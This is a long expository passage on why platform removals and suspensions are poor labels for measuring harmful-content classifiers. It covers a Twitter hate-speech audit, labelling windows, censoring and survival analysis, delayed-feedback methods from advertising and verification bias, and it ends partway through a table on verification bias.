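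### An audit of one day on Twitter

To measure how well removal tracks harm, someone has to judge posts without knowing whether the platform removed them. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, did this for Twitter, now X. They drew 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, from a snapshot of all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. The snapshot captured tweets about ten minutes after they were posted. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's own hateful conduct policy, though they agreed only moderately. Five months later, the researchers used Twitter's developer interface to check whether each tweet was still there.

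On average across the eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 a day in total. The random samples for these languages held 240,000 tweets. Of these, 706 were hateful, and 144 of the hateful tweets (20.4%) were gone after five months. Twitter removed scams and adult content far more often.

| Type of tweet | Number in the random samples | Removed after five months |
|---|---|---|
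| Hateful | 706 | 20.4% |
| Hateful with explicit violence | 60 | 20.0% |
| Scam | 147 | 56.5% |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50.0% |

Of the 144 removed tweets, 61 came from accounts that Twitter had suspended, and 83 had disappeared individually while the account stayed open. Twitter's interface doesn't show why an individual tweet was deleted. If Twitter took down all 83, it acted on 20.4% of the hateful tweets, which is the upper bound. If users deleted all 83 themselves, Twitter acted on only 8.6%, which is the lower bound. Tonneau and colleagues did not count tweets from accounts that their owners had closed or made private. Counting them would have raised the upper bound even though Twitter had not removed those tweets.

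These bounds cover only removals and suspensions after the snapshot. They exclude anything Twitter did in the first ten minutes, and milder measures such as showing a tweet to fewer people. To check for early removals, the researchers searched the whole snapshot for nine phrases that call for killing a protected group, and found five tweets that used them sincerely. Any early filtering therefore missed some of these tweets, but the search can't tell us how many others Twitter had already removed.

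Removal is a poor label for hate because harmless tweets disappeared nearly as often as hateful ones, 20.4% of which were removed. After adjusting for language, retweets, replies and Twitter's own sensitive-media flag, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval −0.4 to +5.6). When they entered hate, scams and adult content in the same model, the increase was 0.2 points for hate, 29 for scams and 17 for adult content.

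Twitter also did not concentrate on the clearest cases. Of the tweets that all three annotators had marked as hateful, 20.4% disappeared, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had marked. There was no detectable difference in how often violent and other hateful tweets disappeared, but with only 60 violent tweets, the comparison would have missed a gap smaller than about 15 percentage points.

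Suspensions are only slightly more informative. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users whose sampled tweet was hateful and 8.2% of the others. In the Arabic sample, it suspended 12% of the users with a hateful tweet and 27% of the others. Among users with similar accounts and similar other tweets from the same day, having a hateful tweet was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of suspension, compared with 4.6 times for a scam or adult tweet. Hateful tweets therefore do seem to make suspension more likely, but much less so than scam or adult tweets.

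### How a perfect classifier would score against removals

Suppose a classifier flagged exactly the 706 hateful tweets. If removals were used as the true labels, its precision would be 20.4%, because 562 of its correct flags would count as false positives. Its recall would be at most 0.8%, because only 144 of the hateful tweets were removed, and the sample's replies alone included 18,217 tweets that had disappeared. Its F1 would be at most 0.015, even though it classified every tweet correctly.

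An operator inside the platform can improve on this by counting only the removals that reviewers recorded as hate speech, which excludes tweets that disappeared because of typos, spam or closed accounts. Hateful tweets that nobody removed would still be labeled "harmless", including at least 562 of the 706.

If removal depends only on whether an item is harmful, and not on whether the classifier flagged it, the distortion follows a simple formula:

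measured precision = precision × removal rate of harmful items + (1 − precision) × removal rate of harmless items

Classifier A flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones. If the proxy label is suspension of the user's account, and suspension follows 20% of harmful outputs and 2% of harmless ones, then it follows 180 + 200 = 380 of the outputs A flags. Measured precision is then 3.5%, while true precision is 8.3%. Suspension follows 20,180 outputs in total, nearly all of them harmless, so measured recall is 1.9%, while true recall is 90%.

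The formula also limits how much we can learn about any classifier from the proxy, because measured precision always lies between the two removal rates. On Twitter, where the estimated gap between those rates is 2.6 points, a classifier whose flags were all correct would score only that much higher than one whose flags were all wrong. Collecting more removals would make the two scores more exact but would not widen the gap.

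### Ranking hateful tweets for review

Tonneau and colleagues also used the annotated tweets to test hate-speech classifiers against human labels instead of removals. They compared widely used open-source models with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Perspective performed best in every language, but no threshold gave it both high precision and high recall. Its area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French, with 0.11 for English.

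They also asked GPT-5.1, a general language model from OpenAI, for a yes-or-no verdict on each tweet. It reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly due to the prompt, which defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. A better-matched prompt or a newer model might do better.

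On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% by hate score were false alarms containing insults or profanity that did not target a protected group. Other false alarms quoted hateful language to report or criticise it.

The same models were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Precision can still be poor in that group because hate is so rare. Only 0.29% of all tweets are hateful, so the half in the top group make up 0.145% of all tweets, or about one in 22 tweets in that group. Removing the whole group would be indefensible, but a reviewer who reads it finds hate about 16 times as often as one who reads tweets at random.

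Tonneau and colleagues then simulated such a review process. They scored each tweet by multiplying its predicted hatefulness by the logarithm of one plus its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Moderators read the highest-scoring tweets first, at 100 an hour. Three moderators read each tweet, so each moderator gets through the equivalent of 267 tweets in an eight-hour day. The researchers used the staffing that X reported in 2023 and assigned 31% of it to hate speech. With that staffing, moderators would prevent 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. The share of hateful tweets they would see ranges from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German. Most hateful tweets would stay up because no moderator had read them, so tweets that were not removed would often not have been reviewed.

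Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. For English alone it would cost 1.3%, well below the UK Online Safety Act's maximum fine of 10% of revenue. Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets would cost about twice as much as preventing 80% of the engagement, because two thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in the first ten minutes, while 11% drew 80% of the reactions.

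The simulation is optimistic because it ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented, although it would already have happened. In practice, the result depends on how well early engagement predicts later exposure. The simulation also assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they read. However, it has three people read each tweet, which costs more than what platforms usually do.

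The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits, but their own figures suggest that both matter. Even with one reviewer per tweet, preventing 80% of the engagement would take 7,222 moderators. If each read 800 tweets a day, together they would read about 5.8 million, or 26 for every hateful tweet posted. Better classifiers would reduce that workload considerably.

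### Studies that predict deletion and suspension

Several researchers have trained models to predict whether content was removed. The models' F1 scores range from 0.27 to 0.88, but the scores measure different things on datasets with different mixes of content.

| Study | What counts as positive | Share of positives in the data | Share in the test set | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrović and colleagues | the tweet is deleted or no longer public | 3.2% of tweets | about 3% | 0.27 |
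| Bhattacharya and colleagues | the tweet is deleted, excluding apparent corrections | 7.05% of tweets | 50% | 0.78 |
| Shevtsov and colleagues | Twitter suspends the account | 4.4% of accounts | 50% | 0.88, then 0.75 on later data |

Petrović and colleagues tried to predict which tweets would be deleted, using 75 million tweets from January 2012 and testing on the last three days of the month. They scored 0.27, while predicting that every tweet would be deleted would have scored 0.06. The author's identity was the most useful information, since some people delete constantly and others almost never do. Swearing made little difference, as users deleted 3.73% of English tweets with a curse word and 3.09% of those without one.

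Bhattacharya and colleagues present their F1 of 0.78 as a large improvement on the older study's 0.27, but they tested on 200,000 deleted and 200,000 kept tweets. On such a balanced set, predicting that every tweet will be deleted already scores 0.67. Their precision of 0.796 and recall of 0.765 imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. If the recall and false-positive rate held on ordinary traffic, F1 would be 0.35 where 7.05% of tweets are deleted and 0.20 at the older study's 3.2%, which is below the older score. Choosing a new threshold would probably raise F1 again, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is worse, but its higher reported score is not evidence of progress.

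They also tested whether deletion indicates regret. Annotators judged that the author might regret 16 of 100 deleted tweets and 6 of 100 kept ones. The difference is probably real, but deletion is a poor label for regret. Five out of six deleted tweets did not look regrettable, and because people keep most of their tweets, most regrettable-looking tweets would still be online. Direct attacks on somebody were almost equally common in the two groups, at 11 deleted tweets and 9 kept ones.

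Shevtsov and colleagues predicted suspensions among 9.85 million accounts that had tweeted about the war in Ukraine. Twitter suspended 433,466 of them. The researchers trained their models on 21 days of data, with equal numbers of suspended and ordinary accounts, and tested them on both that period and the following 21 days. The model that did best on the first period scored 0.88 there and 0.75 on the second. A model based only on profile data, such as the age of the account and how fast it gained followers, fell less, from 0.86 to 0.79.

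A model based on what the accounts had posted fell from 0.83 to 0.00. Its accuracy on the balanced later data was 50%, so it flagged practically none of the suspended accounts. It still ranked suspended accounts above ordinary ones more often than not, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, but the old threshold no longer fitted the new scores.

### Predicting the platform and detecting harm

Predicting whether content will be removed can be useful in itself. Researchers may want to know which tweets will disappear from a shared dataset, and a platform may want to forecast its workload. An app could also warn people before they post something they are likely to delete. For these purposes removal is the outcome of interest, not a proxy for harm, so a model can reasonably use the age of an account to predict it.

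A model that predicts suspensions well does not necessarily detect harm well. The profile model of Shevtsov and colleagues predicted suspensions well without using the content of any posts. The researchers also ran a toxicity classifier on the suspended accounts' posts, and it rated only 2.1% of them toxic. Much of what these accounts posted was cryptocurrency giveaways, advertising and identical messages that used war hashtags to attract attention. The profile model may therefore be a decent detector of spam and fraud, which are also harmful, but its F1 of 0.86 is not evidence that it can recognise threats or hate speech.

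A good hate-speech detector would be a poor predictor of suspensions. In the Twitter audit, only 59 of the 17,638 suspended users had a hateful tweet in the sample, so a detector run only on the sampled tweets would have found at most 0.3% of the suspensions. Some of the other suspended users will have posted hate outside the sample.

An evaluator who has only removal labels can still report how well a classifier predicts removals, as long as the report describes the result that way. To make a claim about harm, the evaluator also needs to check whether the removed items were harmful and how many harmful items were not removed. Tonneau and colleagues needed three annotators for each of 540,000 tweets to do this, and their main random samples still contained only 706 hateful tweets.

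### When an earlier classifier produced the labels

Removal labels are especially misleading when a classifier caused the removals. Suppose the developer in the running example has been using classifier B, which flags 600 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones, and the system automatically blocks everything B flags. The developer now uses whether an output was blocked, as 1,599 were, as the reference label for deciding whether to replace B with A or with a hypothetical perfect classifier. Assume A flags everything B flags, plus 300 more harmful outputs and 8,991 more harmless ones.

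| | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier B | 37.5% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier A | 8.3% | 90% | 14.7% | 100% |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | 100% | 60% | 37.5% |

B gets a perfect score because the labels are B's own decisions. The perfect classifier loses precision because it catches the 400 harmful outputs that B missed, and loses recall because it allows the 999 harmless outputs that B blocked. No replacement can beat B on these labels, and the one that scores closest to B will be the one that best reproduces its decisions, including its mistakes.

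Human review of B's flags removes the false alarms from the labels but doesn't correct the misses. If reviewers read every flag and confirm only the 600 harmful ones, the 400 harmful items that B missed still count as harmless, so B's measured recall stays at 100% and the perfect classifier's measured precision stays at 60%. A new model trained on these labels would also learn to treat the kinds of harm that B misses as harmless.

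Outsiders usually can't tell which removals a classifier caused. Bluesky's "porn" labels do come from an image classifier's scores, so testing a new image classifier against them largely measures its agreement with the old one. Twitter's suspensions may pose the same problem. Shevtsov and colleagues found that suspended accounts were mostly new and posted in bulk, like bots. Twitter's own systems plausibly looked for those same signs, though the study can't establish this. If they did, the study's model was partly reconstructing Twitter's rules.

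### What a policy change does to old labels

A removal also reflects the policy at the time of the decision. In January 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 70,000 accounts for promoting content about QAnon, a conspiracy theory. When Elmas (2023) tried to collect old tweets again that October for *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, he could retrieve only 15% of those that mentioned QAnon, compared with 61% of a random sample from 2020. An evaluator who used removal as the label for harm would have counted most of a classifier's flags on the QAnon tweets as false alarms before the suspensions, but as correct a few weeks later.

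When Twitter suspended an account, it removed all of the account's tweets, including those that would have broken no rule by themselves. Many tweets also disappear for ordinary reasons. Of the topics in the study, the iPhone lost the smallest share of its tweets, and 30% of those were gone within about a year.

Sometimes a platform applies a new rule to content it has already judged. Elmas cites earlier research on content that Twitter had censored but initially left on the platform. Twitter removed 44% of it after changing its hate-speech policy. Relaxing a policy causes the opposite problem, because posts removed under the old rules stay in the data as positives even though the platform would now allow them.

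A classifier's score may rise or fall after a policy change even if the classifier and the posts stay the same. An operator can limit this problem by storing the reason for each removal, its date and the version of the policy that applied. Old items that the change affects then need review under the current policy, including items that were never removed.

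## How does the labelling window change the measured result?

An operator who scores a classifier against removals has to choose a labelling window of W days. A post usually counts as positive if the platform removes it within W days of posting, and as negative otherwise. A post removed on day 12 is negative under a 7-day window and positive under a 30-day one, so the same set of flags can get two different scores.

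Leave aside whether the platform removes the right posts, and treat every post that it eventually removes as a true positive. Let G(W) be the share of these eventual removals that happen within W days. Suppose also that delay is unrelated to the classifier's score, so the platform takes as long to remove the posts that the classifier flags as the ones it misses. After W days, the platform has removed a share G(W) of the correctly flagged posts and the same share of the missed ones. Recall is the first group divided by the two together, so it doesn't change. Precision divides the flagged removals by all the flags, and the number of flags is the same on the first day as on the last. Therefore

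measured precision = G(W) × eventual precision

In a hypothetical sample, a platform eventually removes 3,000 posts. A new classifier, C, flags 3,500 posts, including 2,100 of those 3,000, so its eventual precision is 0.60 and its eventual recall is 0.70. If removal delays are exponential with a median of 10 days, the platform removes half of the posts still awaiting removal in every 10-day period, and the share of eventual removals made within W days is G(W) = 1 − 2^(−W/10). After a week, the platform has removed 807 of the 2,100 flagged posts and 346 of the 900 missed ones. Measured recall is 807/1,153, still 0.70, but measured precision is only 807/3,500, or 0.23.

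| Labelling window | G(W) | Measured precision | Measured recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.7% | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 7 days | 38.4% | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 30 days | 87.5% | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 90 days | 99.8% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The window can also change which of two classifiers has the higher F1. A more cautious classifier than C, with an eventual precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.50, has almost the same F1 as C on eventual labels, at 0.64. With a 7-day window, it scores 0.41 and C scores 0.35. A short window reduces the number of items labelled positive but not the number of flags, so F1 shifts in favour of classifiers that flag less.

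### How long removals take

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used these records to measure the time between posting and removal for decisions in 2024 that the platforms attributed to illegal content. It fitted an exponential curve to each platform's delays. The last two columns below give the values of G(W) that those curves imply.

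| Platform | Removals | Fitted mean delay | Implied share within 7 days | Implied share within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 69% | 99% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 20% | 62% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 8% | 29% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 5% | 20% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 2% | 10% |

These shares are rough. Truong and colleagues found that the exponential curve fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates how many removals come very late. They also found large differences within platforms. On YouTube, about 92% of cases concern copyright, with a fitted mean delay of 276 days. The mean is 12 days for hate speech and 2,362 days, more than six years, for privacy violations. A platform that clears out old videos in one year can produce such a high mean, which is then of little use for predicting removal delays for this month's uploads.

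Most of the delay seems to occur before anyone notices the content. Platforms report a median reaction time of under 24 hours after receiving a notice, so faster review alone would not make labels arrive much sooner.

Other studies of the same database report much shorter delays, partly because they cover different decisions. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that TikTok applied 89% of its decisions on the day the content was created. That figure covers moderation in general, and platforms attribute fewer than 1% of decisions to illegality. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that platforms moderated most of the content posted after the database opened within a few days. But a post from that period can't have a recorded delay longer than the time since the opening, so the data could not include slow removals.

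### When the platform removes obvious violations first

The simple formula for precision fails if the posts the classifier catches are also the ones the platform removes quickly. This is likely, because crude threats are easier for software, users and reviewers to recognise. Suppose the platform eventually removes 500 obvious posts and 500 subtle ones. The classifier flags 95% of the obvious posts and 45% of the subtle ones. Within the labelling window, the platform removes 80% of the obvious posts and 10% of the subtle ones.

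| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually removed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 475 | 225 | 700 |
| Removed within the window | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Of these, flagged (expected number) | 380 | 22.5 | 402.5 |

Measured recall is 402.5/450, or 0.89, although the classifier flags only 70% of the posts that the platform eventually removes. The subtle posts make up half of the eventual removals but a ninth of those inside the window. In general,

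measured recall = eventual recall × (share of flagged positives removed in time / share of all positives removed in time)

Here that is 0.70 × 0.575/0.45. Measured recall is correct if the ratio is 1, which happens when delay is unrelated to the flags.

A second classifier with the opposite strengths would flag 45% of the obvious posts and 95% of the subtle ones. Its eventual recall would also be 0.70, but its measured recall would be 0.51. An operator who compared the two on these labels would keep the first classifier, which is better at catching the posts that moderators already find quickly.

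Dividing measured precision by G(W), the share of all positives removed in time, would correct the result for classifier C but overcorrects it for the first classifier. If the first classifier's eventual precision is 0.60, its measured precision is 0.345, and dividing by a G(W) of 0.45 gives 0.77. The correct divisor is 0.575, the share of its flagged positives removed in time, which the operator can find only by following older flagged posts for longer.

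Real delays differ by type of harm at least as much as in this example. TikTok's fitted mean delay is 1 day for child endangerment and 54 days for fraud, so a 7-day window would include nearly all of the first and about 12% of the second. Bluesky's delays vary even more between categories.

### Errors from reading all the labels on one date

Many datasets have no fixed window. A researcher collects posts for several months and then checks on a single day which ones are gone, so the oldest posts have had months to disappear and the newest only hours. Statisticians call a post "censored" if it was still up when observation ended and may be removed later.

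Suppose the platform eventually removes 1,000 of each month's posts, with a median delay of 10 days as before, and the operator reads the labels at the end of the third month.

| Month of posting | Eventual removals | Removals visible at the end | Measured precision of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 993 | 0.60 |
| Second | 1,000 | 947 | 0.57 |
| Third | 1,000 | 579 | 0.35 |

A chart of these figures would wrongly show that, in the latest month, harmful content fell by 39% and the classifier raised more false alarms. The operator might credit a new policy with the apparent fall and retrain the classifier because of the apparent rise in false alarms.

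The data may not allow a correction. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, examined 870,514 apps that earlier researchers had looked up in the store on two occasions. Apps present the first time and absent the second, 56.1% of the total, count as removed. The data don't record when an app disappeared or whether Google or the developer withdrew it, and a spam app that Google has not yet caught counts as stable. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues used three automatic methods to find apps whose labels looked wrong. Dropping those apps from the training data did not improve the prediction of removal, though the test labels had the same faults.

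Randomly dividing posts into training and test data can make a classifier look more accurate than it will be in use. A spam campaign may be split between the two sets, so the classifier trains on near-copies of the test posts, including some written after them. If the platform suspends an account and removes all of its posts on one day, the label of a training post also reveals the labels of the account's test posts. In use, the classifier would have none of this information. The suspension models that lost accuracy on the following three weeks of Twitter data show how much testing a model on the same period can overstate its accuracy.

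The inputs can also contain information from after the classifier scored the item. A post stops collecting views once the platform takes it down, so a view count taken a month later partly reflects the removal that the classifier is supposed to predict. The number of user reports, an account status of "suspended" and a text field that reads "content unavailable" have the same problem. The Google Play dataset avoids it because its features describe each app as it was when first observed. An operator likewise needs a record of each item's input values as they were when the classifier scored it.

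### Waiting for complete labels

The simplest remedy is to score only items that are at least W days old. With a 30-day window, an operator working on 30 June would use posts from 31 May or earlier. Outsiders may need to allow an extra day or more, because platforms also take time to publish their decisions. The sample must exclude recent posts even if the platform has already removed them. If the operator kept the recent removals and dropped only the undecided posts, every recent flag in the sample would count as correct.

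This gives every post the same chance to become positive, and the only drawback is that the result describes last month's posts. That drawback is serious in advertising, where companies predict which clicks will lead to a purchase. *Personalized Interpolation* (2025) warns that a model which waits seven days for its training labels may be obsolete by then, and *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a 5-minute delay in updating Twitter's advertising models could be very damaging. But these warnings concern training, and an operator can keep retraining on fresh data while evaluating on month-old posts, unless the kinds of harmful content have changed a lot in the meantime.

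Splitting by date removes the later information from the training data. For example, the developer trains on posts up to 31 March, using only the removals recorded by that date, and tests on posts from April, each with its full 30 days of follow-up, so the last label arrives on 30 May. This requires a log of when each label was recorded, because a database that stores only the current status doesn't show which removals had been recorded by 31 March. The newest training posts will have incomplete labels. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on advertising, points out that early labels can miss positives but never add false ones, so a model trained on them underestimates how often the event occurs.

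Reporting results for several windows is an easy way to check whether the choice of W matters. The operator takes posts that are at least 90 days old and computes precision and recall on them using 7-day, 30-day and 90-day labels. If delay is unrelated to whether the classifier flags a post, precision will rise in proportion to G(W) and recall will stay flat. If recall falls as the window grows, as it would in the example with obvious and subtle posts (from 0.89 to 0.70), the early labels overrepresent the posts that the classifier detects most easily.

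A longer window also gives the platform time to correct its own mistakes. Singh and colleagues examined 206,724 post labels that Bluesky reversed. The median time from posting to reversal was 21 hours for "self-harm", 12 to 15 days for "rude" and "intolerant", and 44 to 47 days for "spam" and general warnings. More than half of the reversed "spam" labels would therefore still count as positives 30 days after posting. The operator should store the times of both the label and the reversal, and state which one determines whether a post counts as a positive.

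### Using posts that are too recent

Discarding posts younger than W days wastes what is already known about them. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data on deaths and machine failures, can use the part of the window that has passed. It describes delays with two functions. The survival function gives the probability that the event has not happened by time t, and the hazard is the rate at which it happens at time t among items where it has not yet happened. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) sets out both functions for advertising.

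Suppose classifier C has flagged 1,000 posts, of which 600 are 30 days old and 400 are 7 days old. The operator wants to know what share the platform removes within 30 days.

1. In their first 7 days, all 1,000 posts were under observation and the platform removed 230 of them, 138 old and 92 new. The other 77% survived the first week.
2. After day 7, only the 462 surviving old posts are still under observation. The platform removed 177 of them by day 30, so 61.7% of them survived this period.
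3. The share that survives both periods is 0.77 × 0.617 = 0.475, so the platform removes 52.5% within 30 days.

Counting the removals so far would give 407 out of 1,000, or 40.7%. The Kaplan-Meier curve repeats this calculation at each time a removal occurs. A curve for the flagged posts gives precision for any window up to the longest follow-up. To estimate recall, the operator also needs a curve for the unflagged posts, and divides the estimated number of removals among flagged posts by the estimated number in both groups.

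The method assumes the new posts will disappear at the same rate as the old ones did. If the platform hired more reviewers last week, or a new kind of scam arrived, the assumption will be wrong.

Weighting gives the same result and works for any measure. The operator keeps only posts whose 30-day outcome is already known and weights each by 1 divided by the probability that its outcome would be known. If the platform removed a post in its first week, the outcome is known whatever the post's age, so the 230 early removals each count once. Later removals and survival to day 30 can be observed only for the old posts, which make up 60% of the sample, so each post with one of these outcomes counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. The estimate is (230 + 177 × 1.67) / 1,000, again 52.5%. The same weights can be used to calculate F1 or the area under an ROC curve.

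These weights depend on a correct model of which posts are censored. If some languages or account types are more common among recent posts, the operator has to calculate their probabilities separately, and every group's probability must be above zero. When only a few posts have been up for the full 30 days, each gets a very large weight and the estimate becomes unstable.

### Posts that their authors delete

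If an author deletes a post on day 3, the platform can no longer remove it. Statisticians call the deletion a competing event, because it prevents the event of interest from happening. If we treat the post as merely censored, we estimate a different quantity.

If a platform removes 20 of 100 flagged posts in the first week, authors then delete another 20, and the platform removes 15 of the remaining 60 during the rest of the month, it has removed 35% of the posts. A Kaplan-Meier curve that treats the deletions as censoring gives 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40%, which estimates the share of posts the platform would have removed if no author had deleted any. That estimate holds only if the deleted posts were as likely to be removed as those still up. The platform would probably have removed a post that its author deleted after complaints, but not one deleted to correct a typo.

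The 35% is the right figure for forecasting removals. Neither figure shows whether the 20 deleted posts broke the rules, so to judge the classifier, the operator would have to review saved copies of them. Both calculations also need a record of who took each post down, which the Google Play data lacks and Twitter's interface did not give for individual tweets.

### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

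The corrections so far estimate what happens within a chosen window. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) instead estimates the probability that the event will ever happen. An advertiser who pays per purchase needs to know how likely a click is to lead to a purchase, called a conversion. Conversions can come up to a month after the advertisement, so someone who has clicked but not bought may buy later or may never buy.

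Chapelle fits two models together. One predicts the probability p that a click will eventually convert, and the other predicts the rate λ at which the eventual buyers convert. Both depend on the features of the user and the advertisement. The delays are exponential, so a click that converted after d days contributes

p × λe^(−λd)

to the likelihood, and a click that has not converted by age a contributes

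(1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The first term of the sum is the probability that the user will never convert, and the second is the probability that the conversion is still to come. Dividing the second term by the sum gives the probability that an unconverted click will still convert. The same calculation applies to removals. If a flagged post with p = 0.60 and a median delay of 10 days is still up after 7 days, the probability that the platform will eventually remove it is 48%. That probability falls to 16% after 30 days and 2% after 60 days, so the model treats a post that has stayed up that long as practically negative.

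Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) list the model's assumptions in *Display advertising*. Among them are a true conversion probability that stays fixed over time, no reversed conversions, and hardly any conversions after a known maximum delay. The model also assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which they often don't. Yoshikawa and Imai replace this distribution with a flexible hazard learned from the data, because real delays are often periodic and differ from case to case.

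A later approach assumes no particular shape for the distribution of delays. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, treat the log as if it had ended earlier, say by 30 days. They discard clicks after that earlier date and check which of the remaining clicks had led to a conversion by then. The next 30 days of the log show which apparent negatives were only late. A model trained on these cases estimates how reliable each recent label is, and the conversion predictor is trained with the labels weighted accordingly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, use the same earlier cutoff method to replace each recent negative with its probability of turning positive. Both methods still treat a conversion after the real end of the log as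 one that never happens.

An operator could use such probabilities to evaluate an existing classifier. If each of C's flagged posts that is still up after a week counts as 0.48 of a correct flag, C's measured precision rises from 0.23 back to 0.60. But this estimate depends partly on the correction model's predictions. If that model uses the same features as the classifier, it may make the same mistakes and give high probabilities to posts that the classifier wrongly flagged.

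Incomplete labels also limit what any such model can learn. Suppose the platform has removed 10% of a group of subtle posts. It may have finished, or it may be slow and eventually remove them all. Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show that one can't distinguish these cases using labels without dates, because the data determine only the probability of being positive multiplied by the probability that a positive has received its label. Their paper is about medical diagnosis, where autism, for instance, may go undiagnosed well into adulthood.

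Dates help only if follow-up is long enough for the removal curve to level off. In simulations with 4,000 artificial patients, Weng and Engelhard found that modelling the delays was the best choice only when labelling was selective and the researcher did not know which features made it selective. Methods that assume every positive has the same chance of being labelled did clearly worse when patients' features affected the delay. When the delay was random, nearly all methods had an ROC area of 0.90, so an operator with evidence that delay is unrelated to the content can use a simpler method.

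### An experiment on Criteo's advertising logs

Researchers compare these methods on a log of about 16 million clicks published by the advertising company Criteo, in which conversions come up to 30 days after the click. About 30% of the conversions come within an hour and 13% after more than two weeks. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, October 2026) uses the log to measure how much a short window harms training. It compares a classifier trained on the labels available after a window of between 12 hours and 30 days with one trained on the eventual labels.

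With short windows, the first classifier's area under the ROC curve was about 2 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared by 30 days, and inverse-probability weights reduced it at shorter windows. Gaikwad's estimates imply that a 12-hour window resolves roughly 45% of the uncertainty about the eventual outcome and a 30-day window resolves roughly 98%.

A two-point loss in ROC area is small when more than half of the uncertainty remains, but ROC area depends only on how the classifier ranks users. If late buyers resemble early ones, a classifier trained on the early ones still ranks users well, even though its probabilities are too low. Evaluating on early labels lowered C's measured F1 from 0.65 to 0.35 without any change to the classifier, but Gaikwad scored both classifiers against eventual labels, so the experiment doesn't measure that error. The paper is a preprint by a single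 author, and the Criteo result comes from one simple type of model on five splits of the data.

### What carries over from advertising

The methods of separating "never" from "not yet" and of pretending the deadline was earlier both apply directly to removals, provided that the platform stores dates. Experience in advertising also suggests that no single correction is best everywhere. Ktena and colleagues found that Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data, but all the other methods they proposed beat it with a neural network on Twitter's own data. *MTL-MHOL* adds that correction is informative only where a sizeable share of the labels is wrong at the cutoff. By the fitted curves, a 30-day window would need no correction for TikTok but would miss nine tenths of the removals on YouTube.

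Harmful content is harder to handle than ad conversions in several respects. Roughly 22% of clicks in the Criteo log lead to conversions, inferred from Gaikwad's figures, so there are millions of delays to learn from. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an operator may have only a few hundred removals, spread over categories with very different delays. Advertisers can also define a conversion as a purchase within 30 days, so the definition itself sets the end of the window. Removals have no such natural end, and platforms sometimes reverse them.

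The largest difference is that a purchase enters the log when the customer makes it, whereas a harmful post that nobody notices keeps its negative label no matter how long the operator waits. Most of the hateful tweets in the Twitter audit were still up after five months.

Suppose that, besides the 3,000 posts that the platform eventually removes, another 3,000 break the same rules and nobody ever detects them. Classifier C flags 900 of the undetected posts. Its true precision is 3,000/3,500, or 86%, and its true recall is 3,000/6,000, or 50%, but even an unlimited labelling window gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 70%. The removal curve doesn't reveal this problem, because it also levels off when nobody is going to look at the remaining posts. In a medical study with long enough follow-up, by contrast, a level curve is evidence that the remaining patients don't have the condition.

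## How can missed cases be estimated when mostly flagged items are reviewed?

To find missed cases, reviewers have to read items that the classifier did not flag, but they mostly read flagged ones. In this situation, called selective review, an item's chance of being checked depends on the classifier decision that the evaluator wants to test.

If reviewers read only the 10,890 outputs that classifier A flags, they find 900 harmful ones. A's recall and false-positive rate among these outputs are both 100%, because every output reviewed was flagged. The true recall could be anything from 0.09%, if all 989,110 unread outputs were harmful, to 100%, if none were.

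### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy only if a cheaper screening test looks abnormal, so researchers evaluating the screening test rarely know whether patients with normal results have the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients.

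| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among the biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

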